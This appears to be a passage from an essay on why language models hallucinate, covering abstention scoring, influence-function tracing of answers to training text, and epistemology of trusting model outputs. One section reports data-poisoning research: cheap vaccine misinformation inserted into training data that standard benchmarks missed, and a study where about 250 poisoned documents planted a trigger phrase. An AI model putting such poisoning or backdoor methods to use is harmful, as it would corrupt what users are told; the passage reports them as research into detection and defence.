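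"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, though the paper prints 2.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One declines to answer the remaining 40, and the other guesses and gets 4 of them right.

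| | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, declined | 60, 0, 40 | 64, 36, 0 |
| Score without a penalty | 60 | 64 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 60 | −44 |

Models with similar knowledge differ greatly in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a suitable description of 38.8% of the people and things they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama declined about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%.

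Several models declined far more often, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half of the questions. So the tests don't force every model to guess, although they may still encourage guessing. Declining too often makes a model less useful, and a model that declines often may not decline the right questions. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about terms and entities that don't exist, models that declined more of these questions also tended to decline more questions about real terms and entities.

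The wording of the question also affects how often models hallucinate. In *PhantomBench*, models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent term meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Asking for a meaning presupposes that the term has one, and models often answered such questions even though they had the information they needed to decline.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

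To test whether an answer depends on a particular training document, one could remove the document, train the model again and repeat the question. For a large model this would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. These estimate how the probability of an answer a to a question q would change if a document z counted slightly more in training:

$$\text{influence}(z) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$$

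The last factor gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights θ. The matrix H measures how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place, and the first factor gives how the answer changes when they move. Suppose a model has a single weight, which the document pushes with a strength of 2 and the other data hold in place with a strength of 4. The weight then moves by 2/4 = 0.5 for each unit of extra emphasis on the document. If the answer's log probability rises by 3 per unit of weight, the document's influence is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

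*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The influential documents also mostly differed from one factual question to another.

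For mathematical problems, the answer almost never appeared in the most influential documents. The same documents tended to influence the model's answers to many problems of one type, and they often showed how to solve them, for instance with a formula or code for the slope of a line. A learned procedure and the numbers in the prompt can therefore support a correct slope, but there is no such procedure for working out a birthday.

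Influence functions work worst when many documents support the same answer. If 1,000 documents give Einstein's birthday, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each has little influence even though the answer depends on them as a group. The estimates also rely on approximations that are doubtful for large networks. In addition, Ruis and colleagues searched only a small part of the pretraining data, so a source they didn't find may be in the part they didn't search.

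OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, looks for long, distinctive passages in a model's response that also occur word for word in the model's training text. Within seconds, it shows the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens, but it works only on models whose training text it can access.

An OLMoTrace match doesn't show that the document caused the response, and the tool's developers warn against reading it that way. The model may have learned the fact from a paraphrase, which the search would miss, or produced a common phrase that it learned from thousands of other pages. OLMoTrace is more useful for checking support, because a user can read the matching document and judge whether it is any good. But a match provides no support if, for example, the phrase "born on 3 July" comes from a biography of somebody else.

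### A small amount of medical misinformation

Changing the training text and training again gives much stronger evidence that a model's answers depend on that text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced small parts of the Pile, a public collection of training text, with articles containing false medical claims, and trained models on the result. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written a response then judged whether it was harmful.

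In one experiment, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful responses increased by 4.8%. The misinformation consisted of about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The corrupted models did as well as the others on standard medical benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reveal the corruption. Checking responses against a database of established medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful content.

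The figure of 0.001% may make the models seem more easily affected by false text than they are, because most of the training text has nothing to do with vaccines. If 10 million of the 100 billion tokens concerned vaccines, a million false tokens would make up about a tenth of the training text on that subject. On a rarer topic, 2,000 false articles could outnumber the accurate ones.

The number of poisoned documents may also matter more than their share of the training data. In another study from 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. But clean text doesn't contradict poisoned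 documents about what a made-up trigger phrase should do, so the result may not carry over to false claims about vaccines.

As with wrong labels, training treats false text the same as true text unless something else in the data counts against it. Training also doesn't check whether sources are independent, so a thousand pages that copy one mistake can influence a model more than a few careful studies.

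### The argument that true answers are luck

The philosophers Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman argue in VentureBeat that people who learn facts from a language model don't acquire knowledge, even when the facts are true. They compare these people to travellers in an example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara. The travellers walk towards a mirage and happen to find real water under a rock. Similarly, good evidence for a model's answer probably exists in its training text, but Kallay and Gehrman say it "played no role" in the output. If the user asks for reasons, the model only produces text that resembles a justification.

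The argument relies partly on the idea that a language model merely predicts how a pattern of words will continue. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. It overlooks the later phases of training and treats a system's training goal as a complete description of what the system does. A model trained to predict text may learn to add because adding helps it predict sums. This reply removes one reason to think that models never use evidence, but it doesn't show that they do. Millière and Buckner also warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons.

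A more direct weakness of the comparison with the mirage is that the training text causes the model's answers, whereas the water under the rock did nothing to cause the mirage. When Alber and colleagues changed the text, the answers changed. If Einstein had been born on another day, his biographies would have given that day, and so would a model trained on them.

Kallay and Gehrman could reply that a text stating a claim isn't the same as the evidence for it. In their example, someone says that wildfires in Canada have caused a haze over Tennessee. A model may repeat this because it has read many headlines, not because of any satellite images or wind data. Many answers probably are produced this way, but most newspaper readers also believe the claim on the word of others. Readers can, however, ask whether a newspaper is trustworthy before they accept its report, which pretraining doesn't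 do explicitly. The objection is therefore strongest as a complaint about how models select their sources.

### Forgotten evidence

People also forget their sources. In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Goldman describes Sally, who once read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times*. She still believes broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she learned it. Most people would say her belief is justified, although she can no longer give the evidence. A language model that gives Einstein's birthday correctly may seem to be in the same position, since its weights can preserve the date without preserving the biography it came from.

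Philosophers disagree about what justifies Sally's belief. Goldman says it is justified because she acquired it by one reliable process and kept it by another. If she had read the claim in the *National Inquirer*, his example of an untrustworthy paper, he would call her belief unjustified, even if everything now in her mind were the same. Conee and Feldman replied in *Internalism Defended* (2001) that Sally still has evidence, such as the vividness of her memory and her knowledge that she is usually right about such things. They accept that this makes her justified in both versions, though in the second she doesn't know that broccoli is healthy. Michael Huemer proposed in 1999 that a remembered belief is justified if the person was justified in forming it and has since retained it in the proper way.

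A model meets these conditions only in part. It can retain a fact reliably, but Huemer also requires that it was justified in adopting the fact, and updating its weights doesn't involve judging whether a sentence deserves belief. Conee and Feldman's answer depends on what the model can detect about its own memory. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal numbers help predict whether its answer is right. Those numbers reflect something like the difference between remembering and guessing, though the printed answer often doesn't show it.

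Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that models come close to reliabilist justification but lack reflective justification, which requires access to good reasons. The models pass on claims for which people worked out the reasons earlier. Hila worries that people who rely on such claims will gradually stop learning the reasons themselves. This worry is separate from the one about luck, because it would apply even if every answer were correct.

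A model doesn't need beliefs for a user to learn from it. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because the school requires it. Her pupils can still learn about evolution from her. If reliable statements are enough in her case, a user can learn from a model that believes nothing, provided its statements on the subject are reliable. However, the teacher works from a curriculum that experts have checked, while much of a model's training text has had no such check.

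### Frequent, rare and false claims

The comparison with Sally works best for facts found in many good sources. The training text strongly supports a model's answer about Einstein's birthday, and the answer depends on that text. The answer is also safe, because the model would very likely have given the same date if the training text or the wording of the question had been slightly different. Anyone who calls this answer lucky would have to say the same of most of what people remember from school.

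The luck objection is right when the person never appears in the training text. If the model guesses that person's birthday correctly, its answer is even luckier than the travellers' discovery, because nothing in the text supported that date.

A person who appears once is a harder case, because the model may remember the date or guess it. The easier it is to guess right, the more of the model's correct answers are lucky. In the following invented figures, the model guesses at random whenever it can't remember.

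| Share of answers the model remembers | Correct birthdays | Of these, remembered | Correct yes/no answers | Of these, remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.7% | 75% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 98% | 55% | 18% |

A correct birthday is therefore almost never a lucky guess, even from a model that is wrong nine times out of ten. A user who hasn't checked the date still has little reason to believe it, because she can't tell remembered dates from invented ones. With yes/no questions, a model that is right more than half the time may get most of its correct answers by luck. Under reliabilism, whether the remembered birthdays are justified depends on whether the process is described as "remembering a date" or "answering questions about birthdays". The second description matters more for the user because it is the only one she can apply to the answer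 she gets.

The accounts divide differently over false claims. A model that repeats a common falsehood about vaccines is like Sally with her untrustworthy paper. An evidentialist may have to call the answer justified, as with the mild cases that doctors had labelled "healthy", at least if the training text contains little to contradict it. A reliabilist can deny that it is justified. The luck objection applies only to answers that happen to be true, so it doesn't cover the false answer itself.

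A true answer can be unsafe when misinformation on its subject is common. Suppose a model correctly describes the side effects of a rarely used drug because its training text included three accurate articles and, by chance, none of the many false ones online. Those articles support the answer, and the answer depends on them. It is still unsafe, like the judgement of the driver who happened to look at a real barn among the fakes, because a slightly different selection of web pages would have led the same model to give a false answer.
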